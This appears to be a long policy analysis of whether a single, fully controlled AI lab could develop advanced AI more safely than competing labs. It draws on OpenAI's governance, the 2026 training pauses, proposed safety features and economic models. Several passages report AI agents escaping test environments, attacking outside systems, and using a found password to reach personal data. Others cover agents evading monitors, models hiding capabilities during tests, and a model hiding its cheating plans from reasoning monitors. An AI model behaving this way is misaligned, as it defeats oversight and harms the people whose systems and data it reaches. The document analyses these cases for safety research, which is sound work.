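The OpenAI Foundation has more power on paper. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26 per cent stake. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But the chief executive makes the ordinary release decisions, so the committee has to learn of a problem and choose to intervene. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, adds that the company's articles give the Foundation sole authority over "safety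 and security decisions" without defining them.

The larger weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. In May 2026 all the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, were also directors of the commercial company. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This gives the Foundation a second director who doesn't also help run the business, and Yudkowsky partly trusted him on alignment. But the appointment does not provide the technical command that Yudkowsky had in mind.

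OpenAI's board already had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, and neither structure supplies what it lacked. No division of voting rights can make employees stay or give a nonprofit its own data centres. The safety committee's power may still be easier to use, because a delay to one model is a much smaller change for staff to accept than a new chief executive. OpenAI has also tried to improve the flow of information by setting up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline can help only if they recognise a problem and believe that reporting it will make a difference.

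### Why caution is hard to carry out

Even if the controller holds every part of formal control and the senior managers agree that safety comes first, the lab may still fail to be careful. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) considers a common plan for building advanced AI, in which a lab uses weak AI to help align stronger AI, raises capability in steps, and pauses when the next step looks too dangerous. The author sets aside whether the technical part would work and asks what the company would have to do.

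Before a lab can pause, somebody has to notice that it should. The warning signs may be subtle, and people are especially bad at seeing facts that would force them to abandon a major plan. It helps to employ people whose job is to look for these signs. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company dissolved the team in 2024. Moving its members to other jobs wouldn't necessarily have kept this work going, since researchers who have to ship a product have less time to look for reasons to hold it back.

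The lab then has to stop, which is hard for a large organisation. Suppose the controller cancels a training run that 500 engineers were going to work on for the next six months. Morale suffers if managers tell them to do nothing, but if they are told to find something useful to do, some will probably go on making models more capable. Assigning them new work takes up the managers' attention just when they need to think about the dangerous model. Engineers who don't know the plan may also fear for their jobs and press for an early restart. A lab can avoid some of these problems by deciding beforehand what everyone will do in a pause, as some proposed rules for a centralised project would require.

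Employees who don't believe in the danger may follow the wording of a safety rule but defeat its purpose, and engineers who have sat through pointless tests may do the same with a useful one. A former worker at a biological laboratory told the author that staff there generally did as little safety work as they could get away with, while managers argued for the least demanding safety category. This is one person's account of one industry, but staff and managers could behave this way even without a competitor.

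Some organisations do much better. Nuclear power plants and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers do complex and dangerous work with very few serious failures, and researchers call organisations like these *high-reliability organisations*. Many of the people on the carriers are about 18 and have had six months of training, so reliability can't depend entirely on exceptional staff. But it seems to take a long time to build. Hospitals began trying to copy these organisations around 2007, and a group of five hospitals in Iowa reported large improvements after about eight years of changes to management and culture. It's unclear whether to believe the results, and the group's report doesn't explain what its main measure counts.

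Even if the true figure were four years, a lab that waited until it had a dangerous model to reform itself would need more time than any lead discussed so far. An AI lab's task is probably also harder than a hospital's. Hospital staff often find out when they have harmed a patient, and everyone agrees that this is bad. Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. A lab could follow all its procedures for years without learning whether they work.

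The author's main advice to a new lab is to stay small until it has a sound safety culture and a plan for keeping that culture as it grows. This would be difficult for a well-funded single project. It would presumably employ thousands of people from the start, especially if a government formed it from existing labs, and many of them would have learned their habits during the race that the project was meant to end.

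## What a fully controlled lab could do differently

Premise 4, that time and control together would lower the risk, depends on how the lab would use them. An extra year helps if the lab spends it studying a dangerous model, but not if it spends it making the model more popular with customers. We can test the premise by asking, for each of the main practices of a careful lab, whether rivals or divided authority now hold it back.

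A detailed plan for such a lab comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has put all AGI development under its direct control, and asks how to make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. The project's leaders would have three priorities: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to stay able to give up on building AGI quickly, and to plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. She proposes seven safety features:

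- *Information escalation:* staff must report certain findings to the leadership, through protected channels.
- *Pause protocols:* written thresholds say when work must stop, and both junior staff and leaders can stop it.
- *Board oversight:* a board of technical experts has the legal power to block risky steps.
- *Audit and risk monitoring:* one team checks the project's precautions and another estimates the remaining risk.
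- *A geopolitics division:* specialists follow foreign projects and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model or a power grab inside the project.
- *A verification project:* engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty that limits AI.
- *An automated research plan:* the Board limits how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

A single US project would still have rivals abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse expects its main goal to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries, and she concedes that fear of being overtaken could tempt it to accept some risk of catastrophe.

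### What the labs stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work twice in the second half of 2026.

| Lab and time | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Ended; the largest run started on 28 August |
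| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Models acted on the internet without permission during tests | The company described the training halt as temporary |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
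| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Still delayed, until January at the earliest |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates. Anthropic's halt became public two weeks later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the length of the halt. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety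 guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

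Anthropic's autumn delay is harder to date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported in October that the company had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. In November Amodei announced the six-week delay and gave alignment as a second reason, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Tech Trenches argues that these were the same delay, which Anthropic presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

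The pauses show that a frontier lab can stop and restart major work while its rivals carry on, and that its engineers can do useful work during a short halt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved engineers to safety work during its delay and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

But we can't infer from this what a lab without rivals would do. Both companies had competitors throughout. An 11-day halt also uses up only about an eighth of a three-month lead, so it is weak evidence of whether a lab would stop for a year if it could do so without falling behind.

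The direction of the error isn't obvious either. A lone lab might pause for longer because it would have no competitors to fall behind, but it might also pause less often. Three of these four pauses followed incidents that became public, and a company whose customers can go elsewhere needs to reassure them. A lone lab would have less reason to reassure its customers, and nobody could compare it with a more careful competitor.

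### Compute and staff for safety

Moving staff to safety during a pause is easier than giving safety a fixed share of the lab's resources. OpenAI tried to set aside a fixed share in July 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning AI smarter than people, work it assigned to its new Superalignment team. William Saunders, who was on the team, says its goal was to prepare for the possibility that OpenAI would build AGI and then systems smarter than most humans.

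The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have meant less than it seemed to. The promise covered a fifth of the compute the company had in mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the total. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so the company could put off using most of the compute until the fourth year.

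Rivals probably explain some of this, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't help train the next product. But product teams in a lab without rivals would want the same chips. More fundamentally, the Superalignment team was promised chips but had no control over them. A controller could solve this by giving the safety teams their own data centre, or a fixed monthly share of computing time that nobody else can borrow. Hastings-Woodhouse would also give each approach to alignment its own team, since nobody knows which will work. But a controller who preferred more products could just as easily give the safety teams nothing.

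### Testing

Amodei has in effect said how long a frontier lab should wait, with and without race pressure, before using a new model to develop later ones. Anthropic waits 14 days, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90. UNN attributes the difference to investors and the race. If that is the whole explanation, race pressure cuts 77 to 84 per cent from the wait he thinks right. There may be other reasons, since Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Still, the same person rarely sets a voluntary wait for one company and proposes a mandatory one for all of them.

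Hastings-Woodhouse would tie testing to events instead of a launch date. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 16-fold between two models, OpenAI's rule would lead to four rounds of tests, Anthropic's to two and Google DeepMind's to one. A lone lab could adopt the strictest rule without worrying that a competitor had chosen a looser one.

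Each model would also have to pass four checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing resources. At each one, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

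More testing time doesn't guarantee better tests. A model may recognise that it is in a test and hide what it can do, and another month of the same tests won't reveal this. Many existing tests also measure skills far below those needed to cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants harder tests that check, for instance, whether a model could guide an amateur through the whole process of designing and using a biological weapon. Such tests would be expensive, and researchers may not learn how to make reliable ones in time. She thinks clear evidence that they won't should itself trigger a pause.

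### Who can stop the work

Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume pretraining. Hastings-Woodhouse would take that decision away from the people who run the project.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would need only one senior colleague on duty to carry out the order. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the person who raised the alarm might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams. A credible threat would reach the Board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the Board would decide whether to extend the pause. The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

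Toyota has long given its factory workers a similar power. Any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line. A saboteur in an AI project could abuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

An act of Congress would give the Board binding authority over the largest training runs and over the use of new models in the project's own research. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks, and they would judge only technical safety, not strategy. The scientists who advised on the atomic bomb had much less power. Four physicists advised the committee responsible for nuclear policy in 1945, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

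The AI Board could make minor and reversible decisions by a simple majority, but would need a supermajority to resume training after a pause or to start using a new model internally. If it had five members and required two thirds, two members voting no could block either step.

Staff who object to something less urgent would have a *dissent channel*. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to be required to resolve complaints, not only pass them on. Her example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical disagreement, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Legal protection would cover anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, because proving a specific danger in advance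 may be impossible.

A false alarm does more harm to a lab that has rivals. Suppose staff raise ten false alarms a year and each stops all work for three days. The lab loses 30 days, or a third of a three-month lead. A lone lab would lose the same month each year, but no rival could overtake it, so it could be much more tolerant of mistaken warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that a centralised project could choose one set of thresholds and keep to it without fearing that a less careful company would gain from ignoring them.

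Control is less clearly an advantage here. Under these rules, one person could stop a run but nobody could restart it alone, so nobody would fully control the project. A unified chain of command helps a lab carry out a stop, but dividing the authority makes it more likely that somebody will order one. A controller who accepted such limits would be giving up power for safety, and could probably do so only if the limits were legally binding.

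### Timing of release

Labs seem more willing to delay a release than to delay training. In an October post cited by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay was far longer than OpenAI's 11-day halt. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it has better systems for detecting misuse.

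One reason for the difference may be that a lab can continue its research while it delays the release of a finished model. The delay protects the public from misuse, but does little to prevent loss of control if the lab is already using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's decision to postpone full internal use of one frontier model is more relevant to that danger.

A lab without rivals would no longer have to release a model just because a competitor was about to launch a better one. It could release each model to a few hundred users, wait several months and then expand access gradually. It could also sell only its older models and keep newer ones for study. Both would cost it revenue, and a small group of users would discover fewer faults than the general public.

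### Security

A single project would be a more attractive target for thieves than any lab today. Someone who steals a model now still faces many competitors, but someone who stole the single project's model could become its first rival. The project would therefore need better security than current labs have, and it would remain without competitors only while that security held.

A fully controlled lab would at least have time to improve its defences before training a more dangerous model. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to do this, but had to weigh every extra week against its place in the race. A project without online customers could also disconnect its data centres from outside networks, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. OpenAI took a step in this direction in October, when it barred internet access from its frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier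 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Some failures have little to do with rivals. Hindustan Times reported that four Anthropic models had reached outside computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner left the internet connected, contrary to instructions. While trying to finish an impossible task, an early version of one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Hurry might have contributed, but a contractor in an unhurried project could make the same mistake.

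### Publication of safety findings

Frontier labs already publish long reports on the risks of their models, but they choose what goes in them. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Competition gives labs a reason to leave things out. OpenAI, for example, considers even a general measure of its models' progress competitively sensitive.

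A lone lab could publish its safety methods without helping a competitor, though it would still have to withhold anything that made capable models easier to build. But competition and outside investors force labs to disclose some facts. Anthropic disclosed the four models' escapes in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Hindustan Times says the company had not disclosed them before. A government project would publish no prospectus and could classify its failures.

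Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a substitute: an inspector general who could demand records and investigate complaints. If the project fell under the Defense Department's existing inspector, Congress would receive a report every six months, and the public would see a version without the secret parts within 60 days. This oversight would show whether the project was following its own rules, but it would not let independent researchers repeat an experiment and discover that the project's conclusion was wrong, which is one of the main benefits of publishing.

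### Abandoning a method

Suppose a lab finds that its training method teaches models to conceal their actions. An alternative method avoids the problem but needs nine more months to reach the same capability. If the nearest rival is three months behind, switching would put the lab six months behind that rival. The switch would also delay a lab without rivals by nine months, but that lab would still be first.

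Of these practices, this one probably gains the most from having no rivals, because changing methods can take longer than any lead that labs now have. Labs have made much smaller sacrifices. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model this autumn, but a company can drop one model and keep the method that produced it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he hasn't specified what evidence would convince him.

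Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to decide in advance what would count as evidence that alignment is hard or easy. If models keep deceiving their developers despite repeated attempts to prevent it, alignment is probably hard. If a fix keeps working as models become more capable, it may be easier. She also warns against quick repairs, because training a model not to show a bad behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour. A lone lab would have time to look for the cause, but it would also have spent years and billions of dollars on its existing method, and its managers might resist evidence against that method as stubbornly as managers elsewhere.

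### Safety research without new models

A lab that slows down may also learn about safety more slowly. Ball reports that Amodei has compared studying alignment in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If each generation of models reveals problems that earlier ones were too weak to have, a lab that stops building new models will eventually run out of things to learn.

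This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but a weaker one against moving slowly from one model to the next. Suppose researchers need six months to learn half of what there is to learn from a model, another six months to learn half of the rest, and so on. A lab that moves on every four months will learn 37 per cent of what it could from each model, while one that waits 18 months will learn 88 per cent. The rates are invented, but any pattern of diminishing returns gives a lab a reason to move on at some point. A lone lab could choose that point according to how much it was still learning.

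The relevant comparison is how much each lab understands at the same level of capability, not on the same date. After 18 months, the faster lab might know more in total because it would have studied several models, but it would also have a much more capable model than the slower lab.

Researchers also have plenty to do without building a stronger model. In 2026 agents escaped from test environments, attacked outside systems and used stolen credentials, and researchers can study these behaviours in current models. They can also improve protection for model weights and develop technology for verifying treaties. Hastings-Woodhouse would develop the verification technology outside the main project.

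Labs hope that more capable models will eventually do much of the safety research themselves. If so, slower progress would also delay the models best able to do that research. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly solves this by exempting alignment and security work. A new model can help with safety while staff keep it away from research that would make its successors more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt, and a lone lab would have the same problem unless its auditors could overrule it.

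### When the first failure is fatal

Yudkowsky's more fundamental objection is that trial and error, which scientists usually use to solve hard problems, stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody will survive the first serious failure to learn from it. In his view, developers have to learn everything important from weaker systems beforehand.

Some problems may not exist in weaker systems. A model can't strategically deceive its developers until it understands them well enough, so tests on earlier models wouldn't reveal how a later one would do it. Researchers can try to produce such problems early in a laboratory, but this only helps if they guess correctly what to look for and the laboratory version resembles the real one.

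A calculation shows why this limits the value of time. Suppose a superintelligent system would have ten alignment problems, any of which would be fatal if left unsolved. Five appear early, and researchers solve them. They have to anticipate the other five, and have a 50 per cent chance of solving each one in advance. Their chance of solving all ten is then only 3 per cent. If several more years of work raise the chance for each remaining problem to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 59 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, they would need a 99 per cent chance of solving each one.

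This supports both sides. Extra time could turn almost certain disaster into a better than even chance of success, but only if researchers can get better at anticipating problems they haven't seen. If they can't, the chance stays at 3 per cent however long they wait. Yudkowsky thinks a deadline with unlimited safe retries would be extremely dangerous, and so would a single attempt with unlimited time. Removing rivals would lift the deadline, but researchers would still have only one attempt.

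The events of 2026 give some reason to think that serious problems appear before they are fatal, though we only know about the problems that somebody noticed. The agents that escaped were dangerous enough to be informative, but not so dangerous that their developers couldn't fix the flaws. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI reported patching everything that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

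Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. Most of the practices in this comparison are forms of competent management. Longer tests, better security and a dissent channel help a lab use what it already knows about safety, but the lab would still lack a theory of how to align superintelligence.

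The rules for stopping, by contrast, don't require the lab to solve the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A project that followed her rules would stop before the fatal attempt and wait until the science improved, even if that took decades. A lab in a race can't prevent the attempt by stopping alone, because the next lab will make it. Yudkowsky has guessed that five more labs would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. A single project could refuse to make the attempt for as long as it remained the only one.

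## What an early discovery of a technical risk can change

How much a lab loses by abandoning a dangerous method depends largely on when it learns of the danger. If a small team notices after a few weeks of experiments that a training technique makes models deceptive, it can try another. If the lab has already trained several generations of models this way, sold them to millions of customers and borrowed against future sales, switching methods could take more than a year.

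A lab makes an *early discovery* when it finds evidence that a method is inherently dangerous, and finds it before money, products and reputations depend on that method. A fault the lab can fix while keeping the method, such as a badly configured firewall, doesn't count. A single misbehaving model counts only if the same training would probably produce more like it.

### From a finding to a decision

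An early discovery reduces the danger only if six conditions hold:

- *Someone looks.* The lab pays people to search for faults in a method that appears to work.
- *The evidence is clear.* It persuades people who were hoping for a different answer.
- *Leaders hear and believe it.* A dissent channel can help the news reach them, but can't make them accept it.
- *An alternative is still cheap.* The lab can change methods without losing years of work.
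- *Someone has the authority to switch.* The engineers who built the method can't simply outvote the decision.
- *No rival takes up the abandoned method.* Otherwise the danger remains and the careful lab has only lost its place.

If each of the six conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold 26 per cent of the time. A single project with full control would be certain to meet two of them, because it would have the authority to switch and no rival to take up the method. That would raise the figure to 41 per cent. In practice the conditions aren't independent, since clear evidence is easier to believe and leaders who expect bad news are more likely to pay someone to look for it. Full control would also do little to help if nobody in the project looked for the risk.

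Regulators face a similar problem when they rely on labs for information. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the people best placed to discover a technology's harms often want to develop it further than the regulator would like, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. It recommends rules that leave a developer free to stop when its own research makes it pessimistic. If a developer wants to stop even though it gains more from the technology than the public does, the regulator should want it to stop too. A developer's decision to continue is much weaker evidence that continuing is safe.

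### What a two-month test is worth

Suppose a method has a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. Switching to another method costs the lab 3 months if it finds the flaw early and 18 months if it finds it late. A two-month test catches the flaw 80 per cent of the time. With these invented numbers, the possible delays are:

| Outcome | Probability | Delay without the test | Delay with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
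| No flaw | 70% | None | 2 months |
| A flaw that the test catches | 24% | 18 months | 5 months |
| A flaw that the test misses | 6% | 18 months | 20 months |
| Average | | 5.4 months | 3.8 months |

The test saves 1.6 months on average. It would save time whenever the chance of a flaw was above about 17 per cent.

A racing lab may still skip it, because the two months are certain and come first. Suppose the lab cares only about staying ahead of a rival that uses a different and sound method:

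| Lead over the rival | Chance of staying ahead without the test | Chance of staying ahead with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% |
| 3 months | 70% | 70% |
| 6 months | 70% | 94% |

A lab with a one-month lead loses first place if it runs the test, whatever the test finds. The temptation to skip the test is even greater if the rival uses the same method and doesn't test it. Any flaw would then delay both labs equally, so the leading lab would be certain to stay ahead if it skipped the test. If it ran the test, it would stay ahead only when the test caught a flaw, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A rule requiring every lab to run the test would remove this problem.

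The averages also assume that the lab would abandon a flawed method even if doing so delayed it by 18 months. If it would carry on regardless, it never loses those 18 months, and the test only slows it down. Assuming it would still switch methods early, when switching takes less time, the test would delay it by 2.7 months on average but cut the chance that it ends up relying on a flawed method from 30 to 6 per cent. A lone lab that cares about the danger has a good reason to accept that delay. But its managers might still refuse if the two months of testing fell before an important deadline and the 18-month delay would fall to their successors.

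### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

Society often learns about a new technology over decades rather than all at once from a single test. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms.

In the model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at a random time, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one.

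A planner who counts all the harm moves a sector to the new technology when

gain in output now > μλη × loss from being unable to go back.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will eventually happen, λ is the rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology when it does. The loss includes the old technology's output and all later damage, minus what the new technology still produces. If η were zero, the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. In this model, the only reason to wait is that some choices are hard to undo, which is also why it matters whether a lab discovers a flaw early.

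In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If no disaster strikes, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new one for the first 18 years, nearly a third should have adopted it after 30 years, and all should have adopted it after about 43.

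A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. At 3.8 per cent annual growth, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster growth also makes the technology more damaging if it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses relatively little of them.

Private firms adopt the technology sooner because they count only part of the harm. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm treats damage of four times its sector's output as only twice that output. By their formula, every sector would then have adopted the technology after about 31 years instead of 43, or about 40 instead of 59 in the faster-growing case.

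Each sector has only one firm, so these firms don't race. They move too fast because other people bear much of the damage, and merging all the AI labs would not by itself fix that. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on using the technology, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They leave the effects of competition to later work, so we can't use their gap of 12 or 19 years to estimate race pressure.

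The recommendation to wait depends on assuming that information arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that society learns about harms by using the technology. Faster adoption then tends to be better, especially if it can be reversed, because society discovers harms sooner and can respond. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by use may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly.

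A lab can look for flaws in its method by running small experiments, rather than waiting for information to arrive or letting millions of people use the method first. But some flaws may appear only in large models or in real use. To get reliable evidence of those flaws, the lab must first make much of the investment that makes switching methods hard.

### Three discoveries before AI

Scientists and engineers have faced this kind of decision before. In the three cases below, different conditions held:

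| Condition | Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Ignalina reactor, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looked | Yes, three years before the first test | Yes, before the riskiest experiments | Yes, during start-up tests |
| Clear evidence | Fairly clear, and reassuring | No, the danger was a conjecture | Yes, engineers measured the effect |
| Leaders heard and believed it | Yes | Yes, leading scientists raised it themselves | They heard, but thought the danger remote |
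| Cheap alternative | Not needed | Yes, a delay of some months | Fairly cheap, but about a dozen reactors needed changes |
| Authority to switch | Probably, though nobody had to use it | No single authority | Yes, the Soviet state |
| No rival took up the method | Not tested | Academic rivals held back | There was no rival |

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the theory of the atomic bomb, asked whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to discuss it with Compton in person. Hans Bethe soon found faults in Teller's assumptions, and further calculations indicated that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton would have given up the bomb if the chance of disaster had been more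 than about three in a million. Bethe doubted that anyone had calculated such a probability.

The physicists looked for the danger at the right time, when they would have given up relatively little by stopping. But we can't tell whether their leaders would have stopped, because the answer was reassuring. A real danger would also have threatened the Germans, giving them as much reason to give up the bomb. But they would have needed to make the same calculation or be warned, and wartime secrecy would have made a warning hard to send or to believe.

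Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first explosion. Even then, they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of its Castle Bravo test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing, and the bomb released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what they expected.

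Biologists later agreed to halt some experiments even though their evidence of danger was much weaker. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. Joining DNA from different species soon became much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed this moratorium. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. They kept a few experiments off limits.

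Asilomar is good evidence that competing laboratories, and not only a single project, can act on an early warning. The laboratories competed for discoveries and prestige, and no one controlled them all, but they still held back. They gave up little by doing so, however. The pause lasted about seven months, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and public funders supported restraint. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, didn't exist until 1976. The chance to pause with so little at stake was already shrinking, since Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974. Today's AI labs would have to give up much more, and their investors would have to agree.

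The experiments also proved safer than many people had feared, and the US authorities later relaxed the rules. We therefore can't learn from Asilomar how scientists would have responded to lasting proof that their main method was dangerous. Asilomar also didn't bind everyone. The organisers left weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet biological weapons programme went on to use genetic engineering.

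The response was worse at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, even though the evidence was better. In late 1983, engineers there were starting up a new RBMK reactor, the type used at Chernobyl. They found that lowering the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly increase it. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. If an operator had pulled the rods almost all the way out, lowering them again initially replaced water with graphite in the lower part of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up.

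The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert body that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed this history in 1992. It found that the chief designer had told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised design changes, but hadn't made them. The plants hadn't adopted the operating measures he recommended either. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods during a test, and when they pressed the emergency button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The advisory group thought the rods may have been the final trigger, although the design had other serious faults and the operators had broken rules.

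One state designed, built and ran these reactors, and no competitor could have taken its customers during a repair. The state had the authority to order changes, and it modified the remaining reactors after the accident, but nobody independent of the designers could insist on the changes before it. An engineer at a plant also had nowhere else to take the information, since the state controlled the press as well as the industry. This resembles NASA's treatment of the shuttle's foam, except that the reactors' designer had accepted that the fault needed fixing.

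By the definition used here, the Ignalina finding came late, because the Soviet Union already depended on RBMK reactors for much of its nuclear electricity. Replacing them all would have been enormously expensive, but modifying the control rods would not have been. The failure to do even that is strong evidence that full control isn't enough to ensure that a known risk gets fixed.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

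A recent technical finding in AI did change what labs do. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misconduct. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied a model that often cheated on programming tasks and openly planned the cheating in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to hide many of them but kept cheating, so its written reasoning became less informative.

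Most of the conditions for acting on the finding were met. The researchers had run a direct comparison, so the evidence was unusually clear. Reasoning models were already on sale, but their makers didn't depend on grading the reasoning. OpenAI could reward good results without grading the reasoning, which is easier than replacing a whole training method. The company adopted a policy against grading the reasoning directly, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes keeping the reasoning useful to monitors as a core goal of its research.

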